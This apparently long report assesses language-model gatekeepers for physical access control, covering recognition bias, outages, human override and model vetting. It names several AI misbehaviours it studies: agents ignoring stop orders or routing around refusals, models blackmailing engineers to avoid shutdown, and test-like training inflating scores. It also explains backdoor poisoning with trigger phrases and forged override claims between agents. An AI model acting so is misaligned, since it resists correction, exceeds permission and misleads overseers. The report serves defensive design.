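People with speech impairments could easily be among those ten. Dysarthria, which is slurred or imprecise speech caused by damage to the nervous system, affects about 170 people in 100,000. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems, four conventional speech recognisers and four language models that accept audio, on recordings of eight people with the condition.

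The speech recognition systems got 1 to 8 per cent of words wrong when speakers had mild dysarthria, 18 to 32 per cent when it was moderate, and 52 to 69 per cent when it was severe. On severe dysarthria, the language models did no better than the conventional recognisers, although they could in principle have used context to guess unclear words. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe English word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60 to 53 per cent, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages. Similar instructions did not consistently help Gemini models.

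Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, so the exact rates could differ a good deal in a larger group. The speakers also wore head-mounted microphones, and a roadside intercom would pick up more noise. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of one or two words, so a plain "yes" or a surname might be easier or harder to recognise.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists earlier studies in which speech recognition also performed worse for people with Down's syndrome, Parkinson's disease and cognitive impairment. The differences are not always large. In one of those studies, error rates ranged from 15 to 34 per cent for healthy older adults and from 23 to 34 per cent for those with memory complaints, cognitive impairment or dementia.

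Speech recognisers' error rates also vary with the speaker's accent and ethnicity, and the pattern differs between systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares nine recognisers, some of them built on language models. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on a language model, got 2.8 per cent of words wrong for White speakers and 8.5 per cent for Black speakers. Whisper large-v3, an older kind of recogniser, had a much smaller gap between those two groups (9.4 and 10.2 per cent), but it got 19.0 per cent of words wrong for Indian accents and 3.6 per cent for Canadian ones.

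Such gaps are not inevitable. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two language models that take speech as input transcribed six accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8 and 9.1 per cent. The test apparently used synthesised speech, which may be clearer and more regular than that of real people with those accents.

A misheard word does not always lead to a refusal, and none of these studies measured refusals at a gate. The risk is greatest when every word must be heard correctly. If each spoken digit has a 3.6 per cent chance of error, the system will hear a six-digit job number correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the chance of error is 19 per cent, that falls to 28 per cent. Digits are probably easier to recognise than ordinary words, so the gap may be smaller, but the visitor with the less familiar accent will still have to repeat herself more often. The gatekeeper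 may then treat her apparently changing answers as a sign of lying.

A keypad, card reader or screen for typing avoids the problem because it doesn't require speech. Visitors should also be able to call a human guard by pressing a button, since someone the model can't understand will have trouble asking it for a guard.

### Judgements that depend on who the person is

A model can understand every word and still treat people differently. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to rate, on a five-level scale, how urgently the police should respond. The transcripts came in pairs that differed only in a person's gender or in whether the caller mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect. The researchers collected 19,800 answers in English and Chinese.

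Although the models were instructed to judge only the incident, these details shifted their judgments by an average of 0.207 of a level in ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering with a backpack. When the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the average shift was only 0.015. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

Islamic dress or a Muslim name sometimes raised the urgency the models assigned and sometimes lowered it. For a man who left a bag at an underground station, these cues raised the average urgency by 0.39 of a level in English. For a man loitering near a monument, they led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to lower the urgency by 1.67 levels. At a gate, overstating the urgency would turn honest visitors away, and understating it might admit someone who should be checked more closely.

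Guey and colleagues asked each question 30 times but used only ten sets of opening and closing phrases, so the 30 answers are not independent and the statistical results are probably weaker than they look. Police dispatch is also a different task from guarding a door. The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls still matters for gatekeeper design, because if a policy engine handles everyone with a valid card and a matching record, the model is left with the ambiguous cases, where judgement in the study varied most with who the person was.

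The average shift was eight times as large for DeepSeek V3.2 as for Llama 4 Maverick. Shifts due to gender were about twice as large in Chinese as in English, while those due to race were about half as large. A site could test its own gatekeeper the same way, by keeping the visitor's story fixed and changing only the name, accent or language. It should count wrongful admissions as well as refusals.

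### Ambulances and fire engines

An ambulance crew can look much like impostors because they arrive without an appointment, are not on the list, claim authority and say the matter is urgent. Such behavior warrants suspicion, since GAO's investigators got past guards by posing as law enforcement officers. But training a language model more firmly to resist urgency and claims of authority may also make it more likely to keep a real crew waiting.

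None of the persuasion tests on language models included a real ambulance crew, so they give no estimate of how often a model would refuse to let one in.

A site can avoid leaving the model to decide whether to admit an emergency crew. Someone inside has usually made the emergency call, so the control room can send a guard to meet the crew. If nobody inside knows about an emergency, the guard can ring the ambulance service on a number the site already has to confirm the call. The guard can also stay with the crew while they work. For fires, many US buildings keep keys in a locked outdoor box that only the fire service can open, even if every computer in the building has failed.

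### When the system stops working

An outage stops everyone from entering. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. At a gate with 2,000 entries a day, spread evenly, that would affect about 730 people a year, the same number as a refusal rate of 1 in 1,000, but all at once. A gatekeeper may also need a speech recogniser, a network connection and a model to work at the same time. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the whole system is down for about 26 hours a year.

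The best-known outage to affect physical access to a site happened at Facebook on 4 October 2021 and did not involve a language model. During routine maintenance, a command accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from each other and from the internet. A tool should have stopped the command but had a bug, according to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021). The company then sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them.

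Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* repeats a New York Times report that staff could not enter buildings because their badges had stopped working, and that security engineers could not reach server rooms. Facebook's own account of the outage does not mention badges. In *Facebook Is Down*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) reported hearing that the badges failed because they had to contact a server that was unreachable. This explanation is hearsay but plausible. If it is right, the outage locked out the people who could repair the network.

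Language model services can also have outages. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A gatekeeper that reached its model through Cloudflare would have stopped answering, even if the model was running normally.

### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

When power or control fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks and a fail-secure lock stays locked. Magnetic locks are fail-safe because they hold the door only while current flows through them. Many electric latches are fail-secure. They keep people out during a power cut, but people inside can still leave by using a mechanical handle.

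Fire rules for doors are mainly about letting people out. US building codes generally require that people can open an exit door without a key or special knowledge. Some buildings may use locks that delay an exit for 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval, provided that they release at once when the fire alarm goes off or the power fails. A language model should have no part in letting people out, because nobody should have to persuade it to open a door during a fire.

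A classified room should usually have a fail-secure lock with a mechanical handle on the inside, because a fail-safe lock would leave the room open to anyone during a power cut unless a guard stood at the door. A fail-safe lock makes more sense at the exit from a crowded lobby, where the danger of trapping people is greater.

When the model stops answering, either kind of lock still has power and is waiting for a command. The software around the model therefore has to treat silence as "no decision", keep the door locked from the outside and call a guard after a few seconds. If it opened the door, anyone who could cut the connection could get in.

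The site also needs a way to control entry without the model. During an outage, the small processors near the doors can keep checking cards, so most employees may not notice, but visitors need a person to check them in. The table shows a fallback for each kind of failure.

| What has failed | People with cards | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The card reader works as usual | A guard answers the intercom |
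| The site's network | The door's own processor checks a stored list | A guard uses a printed list and a telephone on a separate line |
| The power | The reader runs on a battery, then a guard with a key takes over | They wait outside unless a guard can verify and escort them |

A stored list can be out of date. If the site cancelled someone's card an hour before the network failed but the door's processor had not yet received the change, the card would still work. Frequent updates shorten this delay, and a classified room could also require a guard at the door until the connection returns.

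Staff also need practice at working without the gatekeeper. Facebook had long run drills in which it took whole data centres offline, and it credits those drills with helping it restore its services smoothly. However, it had never simulated losing the network that connected the data centres. A site could switch off its gatekeeper on an ordinary weekday morning, with extra guards on hand, and measure how long the queue gets.

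## Whether a human can overrule the system in time

Operators who worry about a gatekeeper system's mistakes usually back it up with a human guard. The guard has human override, which is a named person's power to stop, reverse or replace the system's decision. Override protects the site only if the guard notices a mistake in time to correct it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring, which requires information good enough to reveal a problem, from intervention, which requires the means to stop it. A guard needs both, because an excellent camera feed is not enough without control over the lock, and a stop button is not enough if the guard can't tell when to press it.

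### Before, during or after entry

| | Approval before entry | Supervision with a power to stop | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The request, the records and a visitor outside a shut door | Live video, and the system's decisions as it makes them | Logs and recordings |
| How long they have | As long as the visitor can wait | Seconds, or a few minutes if a second door holds her | Hours or days |
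| What they can still reverse | Everything, because nobody has entered | The visitor's progress, if guards can reach her | New badges and changes to the access list, but not what an intruder has read or taken |

The confirmation step in Acre Via is an example of approval beforehand. Supervision is less safe because it leaves much less time to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with a full record in front of them typically took 33 to 39 seconds to decide whether an AI agent's next action was acceptable. A visitor walking at an ordinary pace covers about 45 metres in 33 seconds. If a supervisor starts to think when the lock releases, the visitor will be well inside the building by the time the supervisor decides, unless a second locked door stops her.

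Letting someone in often cannot be undone, but a guard can usually correct a wrongful refusal. If the system turns away a contractor who has come to repair the cooling unit, for example, a guard can let her in ten minutes later. Refusals during emergencies are the main exception. Human approval therefore matters most for opening the door, as long as people the system refuses can reach a guard.

### Why the error rates do not simply multiply

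Suppose the model wrongly decides to admit an impostor in 1 per cent of attacks, and a guard misses 10 per cent of those errors. Impostors then get in once in 1,000 attacks, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for intelligence facilities. To meet that limit, the guard could miss no more than 1 per cent of the model's errors.

The full calculation is

P(impostor gets in) = P(model errs) × P(guard misses it, given that the model has erred).

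Using the guard's ordinary miss rate for the last term is too optimistic if the same impostors fool both the model and the guard. For example, if a tenth of impostors are well prepared, and the model admits 10 per cent of these and none of the others, it admits 1 per cent of impostors overall. If the guard catches every clumsy impostor but no well-prepared ones, he misses 10 per cent overall. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.1 per cent, but the real figure is 1 per cent, because every impostor who gets past the model also gets past the guard.

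Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before risky actions. Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check by another model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the routine prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

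The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so adding a person to the check would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have caught about 16.

The testers in that trial didn't see the automatic check's verdict. A guard who reads the model's conclusion first is likely to share even more of its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of agents that attackers have manipulated, argues that people who delegate work to an agent shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done. A guard who sees only a summary that the contractor's details match has little reason to ask anything else.

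### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices. One group saw only a short description of each request. A second group also saw the exact details of the action. A third saw all of this plus the original restriction and a full log. A fourth saw the same facts as the third, organised around the action's consequences.

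| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Honest requests refused | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

More evidence cut the share of unsafe approvals by more than half, but it slowed decisions and probably led to a few more wrongful refusals. Organising the evidence may have helped further, though the difference between the last two groups could be chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each of those groups approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

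Non-experts supervising everyday tasks did no better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people oversee a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its assigned task. People who reviewed each action separately let through 40.3 per cent of the out-of-task actions. Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. With these rules they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60 per cent of the out-of-task actions. Fewer prompts alone evidently don't make people more careful.

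Skilled reviewers also miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Knowledge of Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not. At a gate, this would favour a guard who knows the site and its people over one who only knows the software.

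The next table applies these rates to a gatekeeper that errs in 1 per cent of attacks, assuming that guards would miss errors as often as the participants did.

| Study | Errors that people missed | Impostors admitted | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 24.2% | 0.24% | 24 times |
| Yan, approval of each action | 40.3% | 0.40% | 40 times |
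| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 0.55% | 55 times |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 60.6% | 0.61% | 61 times |
| Anthropic | 86.4% | 0.86% | 86 times |

None of these people were guards, and none could see the person they were deciding about. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI relies mostly on artificial checking tasks like these. A trained guard who loses his job if an intruder gets in may well do better. But the table shows that a guard could do much better and still leave the combined rate far from the limit.

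### Watching for something that almost never happens

Intruders are also rare, a condition that most of these experiments left out. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance showing that people detect a rare signal less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces the worry about automation back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails.

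In the Claude Code trial, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These counts are small, and a visible failure made no difference to detection across the whole study, so any boost to attention was probably brief.

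Suppose an intruder arrives about once every 50 days and a guard handles 20 unlisted visitors a day. Even if every intruder came as an unlisted visitor, the guard would deal with about 1,000 honest people between one intruder and the next. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, every second request was unsafe, which must have kept people suspicious.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent it gave in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those prompts were surely harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files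 and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

### A cancelled alert that police still answered

In October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, overruled an AI system correctly and within two minutes, and armed police still handcuffed a teenager. The county's schools use Omnilert, which looks for guns in camera images and does not involve a language model. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline for Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October:

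- At 7.04 the system issued an alert.
- By 7.06 two school safety officials and a police department facilitator had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7.23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet. Body-camera footage shows officers doubting the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, but by then they had detained him.

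Maryland's inspector general for education later found why the cancellation failed. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could hide the cancellation text that followed. The principal tried to reach safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police cleared the grounds. Under the district's procedures, the principal had received the alert for information only and should have dealt with the central safety office.

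The official accounts confirm that reviewers cancelled the alert, and attribute the failure to what happened next. Fifteen people had received the original notification, and it stayed on their phones after the cancellation. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. At a guarded site, an override should replace the original alert on every screen showing it, and dispatchers should check the alert's current status before sending anyone.

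The reviewers themselves did well, even though fewer than 1 per cent of the system's thousands of alerts had required the police. People can catch a machine's mistake when they can see the picture and their only job is to check it.

### The guards at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the storage building. The alarms worked, but *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that a guard arrived about 20 minutes later and that staff had ignored the alarms because false ones were routine.

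The official report is more cautious about the cause. In the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), a senior official says only that false alarms, together with too many stopgap measures for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency". Y-12 did take steps to reduce false alarms afterwards, so its managers evidently took the problem seriously. But the report describes several other failures that night:

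- One officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him.
- Another had the intruders on his camera screen and did not notice them.
- A fixed camera covering the place where they broke in had been out of service for about six months, and guards starting a shift did not learn which equipment was broken.
- Officers heard the protesters hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers, who often turned up at night unannounced.
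- The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle on a phone call and saw the protesters only when they walked up to him.

A federal letter quoted by Oak Ridge Today added that the site's procedures for several alarms at once were inadequate.

The guards at Y-12 had the authority, the weapons and, in one case, a live picture of the intruders. But they had no reason to think this alarm differed from the others, and they had an innocent explanation for the hammering. A language model might have helped them by checking the maintenance schedule and reporting that nobody was due to work there, but it would have made things worse if it had merely guessed "probably maintenance".

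### What a workable override needs

For each door and shift, the site should name one person who decides whether to override the system, and everyone else who receives the alert should know that the decision is not theirs. At a classified room this person needs a clearance, so the cleared occupant whom the rules already require is an obvious choice.

The guard reviewing the system's decision should see the raw video, the original work order and the site's record of what the system has done, as well as the model's summary. A guard who forms a view from the records before reading the model's recommendation is less likely to adopt its mistake. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its automatic check on an agent's actions. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. If a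 visitor isn't on the list, the guard should also verify them personally through a separate channel.

The control that locks the door must bypass the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and it tried another route. A guard's switch should therefore act directly on the door controller and disable the model's unlock command until someone restores it.

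The post also needs a duress signal for a guard under threat. The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, says sites should define a response to duress PINs and tell users what will happen when they enter one. A guard who doesn't know whether the code opens the door or keeps it shut may be afraid to use it.

Drills show whether the oversight works, and sending unannounced test impostors also means that impostors turn up more often. A site might send one a week and record how many the guard stops and how long the response takes. The guard must get no advance notice. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector visiting Y-12 after the break-in found the next day's written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. An earlier inquiry, published in 2004, found that two guards had seen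 computer simulations of a performance test's scenarios before the test.

Finally, the site has to limit how many cases reach one person. If cases arrive at random and take *s* minutes each on average, and the guard is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before he starts on a case at

*s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

If a case takes a guard five minutes on average, six cases an hour keep him busy half the time, and visitors wait an average of five minutes. At ten cases an hour the average wait rises to 25 minutes, and at 11 it rises to 55. Long before waits reach that length, the guard will probably start approving people to clear the queue. These figures come from a queueing formula that assumes the length of cases varies widely, so real waits might be shorter, but they would still rise sharply as the guard neared full capacity. Once a guard reaches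 his limit, new cases should go to a colleague, or the visitors should wait outside a locked door.

How well the system chooses which cases to send to a human also affects the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6 per cent of cases and the other 39.2 per cent. A buyer who compares gatekeepers on accuracy alone could need a third more guards to review cases.

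### How an impostor could use the override

An intruder can exploit any procedure for overruling a refusal, most easily by claiming that someone has already used it. In a test described in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent told another that it was forwarding a "binding compliance override" from a data protection officer, although none existed. Across the deception tests, the agent with the power to approve agreed in 40 to 44 per cent of conversations that contained a false claim, compared with 27 per cent of those that did not. The conversations may have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not explain the whole gap. A gatekeeper should accept an override only through the authorised person's own login or a physical key, never through a message in the conversation.

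An impostor can also target the human guard. She might phone the post posing as the head of security, or give the gatekeeper details that make its summary reassuring. With accomplices, she could send a dozen confused visitors to the gate at once and arrive when the queue is longest. If she repeatedly tripped an alarm and left, the guards would learn to ignore it. The NPSA guide advises sites to plan for operators who ignore frequent alerts.

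Overrides are much less dangerous if restricting access is easier than granting it. Anyone on duty should be able to lock a door, pause the gatekeeper or call for help without permission. An impostor who misused these powers could at worst cause delays. Opening a door against the system's refusal should require a named person, a recorded reason and a check that the visitor cannot influence.

### When two people should decide

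Under a two-person rule, an action takes effect only when two authorised people approve it separately. The rule mainly protects against a guard who has been bribed, threatened or completely convinced. According to the NPSA guide, one advantage of automatic access control is that it cannot be "distracted, suborned, persuaded or threatened". That is true of a card reader, but a guard is vulnerable to all four, and a language model can certainly be persuaded. The guide also warns against creating any "super-user" with unrestricted access, since that person's mistake or dishonesty would undo every other control.

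The gain from adding a second person depends on whether that person really checks the request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best-informed reviewers approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 14.2 per cent of honest ones. If two such reviewers decided independently and both had to approve a request, about 6 per cent of unsafe requests would get through, but about 26 per cent of honest requests would be refused. If the second reviewer simply followed the first, the site would be paying a second salary while unsafe approvals stayed at 24.2 per cent.

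Two people who look at the same forged work order will tend to make the same mistake, so they should check different evidence, with one calling the host while the other inspects the visitor's documents. Adding a second person also does not fix poor communication, which was a problem in Baltimore County even though three people had agreed to cancel the alert.

The two-person rule is worth the extra work for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as opening a classified room to someone the policy engine has refused, adding a name to the access list, or silencing several alarms at once. Using it for every visitor would double the workload and encourage the second person to stop checking. Locking a door should never require a second person.

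### Keeping people for the exceptions

Many engineers would draw the opposite lesson from these experiments. If people miss most of an AI's errors, slow everything down and turn away honest visitors, they would argue, a site should automate the routine decisions and call a person only when something unusual happens. Anthropic's data provide the strongest support for this view. In the company's trial, the automatic check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference is in the same direction as in the trial.

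This argument is right for people with valid cards, and sites accepted it long ago. Nobody wants a guard to approve 2,000 card entries a day. The same data suggest that people look harder at bigger and less frequent decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes and only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, although some plan rejections must reflect taste more than caution.

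It is hard to decide which visitors count as exceptions. If the gatekeeper chooses whom to refer to a guard, it will refer those it finds suspicious and miss any impostor who has fooled it. Anthropic's automatic check has a similar fault. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had recognised the danger but mistook an earlier remark by the user for permission. A contractor's claim that the supervisor approved her visit gives a gatekeeper the same kind of evidence.

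Fixed rules can decide which cases go to a guard. A policy engine sends the guard every unlisted visitor, whatever the language model's assessment, and every request to change the access list. With 20 unlisted visitors a day, the guard would have time to call each host. A second model could also check those decisions and would probably catch some of a tired guard's errors. Anthropic has the strongest evidence for replacing human approval and sells a product that does so, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

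## Approving the model, its supplier and its use

Employers investigate, train and test human guards before posting them to a sensitive site, and keep checking on them afterwards. A language model gatekeeper needs similar scrutiny, and so does its supplier, which can change how the model behaves at every gate without sending anyone to the site.

### How a nuclear plant checks its guards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the country's civilian reactors. Its rules in *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* cover the training, testing, qualification and requalification of a plant's security staff, armed or unarmed. Guards must requalify at least once a year. Before a plant lets them work unescorted, it checks their criminal, credit and employment history and arranges a psychological assessment. Colleagues must report worrying changes in their behaviour.

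The US government puts people who handle classified information through similar checks. It judges them all against the same guidelines, vets them continuously and monitors what they do on classified networks (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). The repeated checks matter because a guard who passed every test in March may be deep in debt by September, and a foreign intelligence service may try to exploit that.

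### Vetting a model

Each of these checks has a rough equivalent for a model.

| Check on a guard | Nearest equivalent for a model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | The supplier's records of how it trained the model and who could alter it | Anything an attacker hid in the training data |
| Training for the post | The site's instructions, or extra training on its rules | Situations that nobody foresaw |
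| Qualification test | Tests at the site's own entrances, with skilled impostors | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Yearly requalification | New tests after every update | Changes that the supplier doesn't announce |
| Observation by colleagues | Monitoring of the model's decisions and commands | Bad decisions that look routine |

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, point out that most US rules on insider risk define an insider as a person. Existing programmes may therefore not cover a model, even one with access to classified networks. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm it can do if it gets past both. They go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model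 has no debts or relatives for a spy to exploit, and it can work at many gates at once, which a human guard cannot. But their main recommendation, that a model's approval should be open to withdrawal at any time, suits a gatekeeper well.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect a model that behaves well under evaluation and badly afterwards. This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as a model that passes these tests. Testing is still worthwhile, because researchers have caught models misbehaving this way. But a pass is only partial evidence that a model will behave well once deployed, so monitoring has to continue.

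A supplier can change a model that runs on its own computers overnight. The site should fix the exact version in the contract, require notice of any change, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails its tests. A new speech recogniser, a rewritten set of instructions or a connection to another database can matter as much as a new model. When a security fix is urgent, the site may have to choose between a model with a known weakness and one that nobody has tested at its gates. A site with enough guards can instead switch the gatekeeper off for a few days while it tests the fix.

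### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a model before the site buys it. Developers train models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase appears.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to test whether larger models are harder to poison. With 250 planted documents, a trigger phrase made models of every size tested produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text, whereas researchers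 had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

A gatekeeper that dropped its rules would be much worse than one that produced gibberish. In a second set of experiments, the team gave existing models extra training (fine-tuning) on data that included some poisoned examples. The models then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but still refused them when it was absent. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

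Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a planted trigger. They did not test whether a trigger planted in the original training text survives a developer's later safety training, or whether a trigger can cause complex actions, such as misusing a tool. Their study is good evidence that planting a trigger takes very little text, but not that anyone could make a current model open a door this way. Fine-tuning may be the more realistic danger. If a site trains a model on its own visitor records, a handful of contractors may be able to edit that data.

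Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a backdoor. If the trigger is three words in a set order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a different one in each of 30,000 conversations would have about three chances in 100 million of finding it. A policy engine that requires a valid card protects the door even if nobody finds the trigger.

### The supplier's access and the visitors' data

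Suppliers often keep remote access to the systems they maintain. A support engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's password, may then be able to read the visitor list or rewrite the gatekeeper's instructions. Pistillo and colleagues describe one insider, a network engineer in San Francisco, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. A site can keep the remote connection closed until the supplier asks for it, and have someone on its own staff watch each session.

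Visitor data is sensitive even when each entry looks harmless. A foreign intelligence service could work out what is happening inside a site from a sudden run of late visits by one specialist contractor. If the gatekeeper runs in the supplier's cloud, the record of those visits leaves the site, perhaps along with recordings of the visitors' faces and voices.

A procurement memo, M-25-22, gives US agencies some protection by barring the use of their nonpublic data to train outside AI systems without their consent, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This rule does not prevent theft from the supplier's servers, and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that the memo exempts AI bought as a component of a national security system. Running the model on the site's own computers keeps the data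 on site, but the site then has to maintain the model itself, and some of the best models may not be available to run this way.

### One model at every gate

Sites that use the same model as a gatekeeper share its weaknesses. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working at each of 20 sites. If the guards' mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that the attack works at one or more sites, but practically no chance that it works at all 20. If all the sites use one model, and the attack either works on that model or doesn't, there is a 95 per cent chance that it works at none of them and a 5 per cent chance that it works at all 20.

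The average number of break-ins is one in both cases. A company that insures car parks might not care about the difference. A government with 20 weapons sites would, because it can send reinforcements to one site but probably not to 20 on the same night.

Using different models at different sites limits the damage from any one attack. However, each model then needs its own tests, and an attacker who can choose a site will pick the one with the weakest model.

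### Whether a model might work against its employer

So far the danger has come from people who deceive or tamper with the model, but the model itself may also be a danger. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies in simulated workplace dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem in Anthropic's models mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with few tasks in which the model used tools. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced its rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing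 a dilemma had the same effect, but used far less text and carried over better to other situations.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the 2025 test, according to The Next Web (2026). That is progress, but a perfect score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, which gave them the same advantage as the guards at Y-12 who saw a test's scenarios in advance. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

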